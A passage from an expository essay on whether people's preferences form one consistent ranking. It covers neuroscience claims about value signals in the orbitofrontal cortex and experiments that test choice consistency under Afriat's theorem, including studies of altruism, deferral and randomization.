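An economist can interpret this refusal as a very high price combined with a strong wish not to be someone who discusses it. Dignity would then enter the utility function much as fairness does for the responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10. This interpretation would be hard to defend if people still refused every sum and every probability when they knew that nobody was watching and understood that the money would save more lives than would be lost by accepting it. The opposite view, that people give sacred values infinite weight, is already hard to defend, because describing the trade differently can make people willing to accept it, which should not happen if their price were infinite.

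### A common currency in the brain

Some neuroscientists think the brain has the common measure that philosophers failed to find. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered two monkeys different amounts of two juices while recording from 931 neurons just above the eyes. They used each monkey's choices to work out the relative value it placed on the juices. One drop of grape juice might be worth three drops of apple juice, for example. Some neurons fired at about the same rate whether the monkey chose one drop of grape or three of apple. Their activity varied with the value of the chosen drink, whichever juice it was and wherever it appeared on the screen.

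Brain scans suggest something similar in people. Vikram Chib and colleagues (2009) found that activity in one region at the front of the brain rose with how much participants would pay, whether for snacks, souvenirs or gambles for money. There is also evidence in monkeys that such signals affect decisions. Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues (2020) applied weak electrical currents to the same area as in the juice experiment while monkeys considered an offer, and could shift which juice the monkeys chose.

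Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv reject this interpretation in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021). They point out that an animal can choose well without computing a value for each option. It might compare the options feature by feature, or learn what to do in each situation without storing how good the results are. Behaviour that fits a utility function is therefore no evidence that the brain contains one. They also argue that the recordings can be explained in other ways. A better drink also attracts more attention and leads the animal to expect a different experience, and a neuron that responds to either will seem to respond to value.

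The stimulation experiment suggests that the signals are more than a by-product of the choice, but it does not show that they represent an amount of value. The current could have changed the monkeys' choices by making one juice more noticeable. To settle the matter, experimenters would need to vary value separately from everything that usually accompanies it, including attention. If the signal then followed attention rather than value, Hayden and Niv would be right about those neurons.

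Even if Padoa-Schioppa and Assad are right, they have not found a unit for comparing a friendship with a salary, since their monkeys chose only between drinks. Padoa-Schioppa also reported in 2009 that these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same rise in firing represents a small difference in value when the range is narrow and a large one when it is wide. Such a scale could help an animal choose between the options in front of it, but it has no fixed unit that could carry over from one decision to another.

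### Testing for a single ranking

Afriat's theorem lets economists test the one-ranking claim using only people's purchases. A utility function can explain a set of purchases only if they contain no circles, such as the one formed by the shopper's two trips for books and wine. Since nearly everyone makes some mistakes, economists usually measure how bad the circles are by how far all of a person's budgets would have to shrink, in the same proportion, before the circles disappeared. The score is the fraction of the budget left, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. The shopper spent 9 each time when she could have bought the other basket for 6, so her budgets would have to shrink by a third, and she scores about 0.67.

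Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues gave such a test to 1,182 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). Each participant made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average consistency score was 0.88. Scores varied a good deal, and younger, richer and better-educated people tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

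Consistency might help people to save, or something else might cause both. Studies of schooling give mixed evidence on whether consistency can be taught. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues (2018) found that girls in Malawi who had been randomly selected for a year of financial support at secondary school scored higher for consistency four years later. James Banks, Leandro Carvalho and Francisco Perez-Arce (2019) tested about 2,700 people in England born shortly before or after the date that decided whether they had to stay at school until 16, and found no effect of this requirement on their decisions.

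We can learn little about Ruth from Choi and colleagues' test, because both accounts contained money, so a miser with a settled attitude to risk would score 1. The one-ranking claim depends more on whether people stay consistent when money competes with something else. James Andreoni and John Miller tested this in *Giving According to GARP* (2002), whose title refers to the condition in Afriat's theorem. They had 176 students divide money between themselves and a stranger, and varied how much the stranger received for each dollar given up. About nine in ten made choices with no circles. Just under a quarter of the students were simply selfish, but the rest gave money away, and most of them also chose consistently.

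This is the best support for the claim that a utility function can include concern for others. Such concern also appears outside the laboratory. In *Social Preferences and Environmental Externalities*, Campos-Mercade, Ek and colleagues (2025) found that most of 3,718 participants gave up substantial sums to avoid harming other people, and that those who gave up more also produced less unsorted rubbish at home.

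These experiments cannot detect gaps in people's preferences, because everyone had to choose something. In *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues let some participants pay a small cost to put off choosing between real goods. The choices these participants did make were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose every time. Some of the circular choices in ordinary experiments may therefore come from people who had no preference but had to choose anyway.

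In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported another sign that people's preferences have gaps. They asked people the same question three times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated. Most people changed their answer at least once when neither option was clearly better, and some paid to let a coin decide. Someone who was indifferent between the options would have no reason to pay for the coin toss. A defender of complete preferences can say that these people ranked the coin toss above both options, perhaps because they did not want to be responsible for the result. But that ranking doesn't include which of the two options they preferred, which is what the experimenters had asked.
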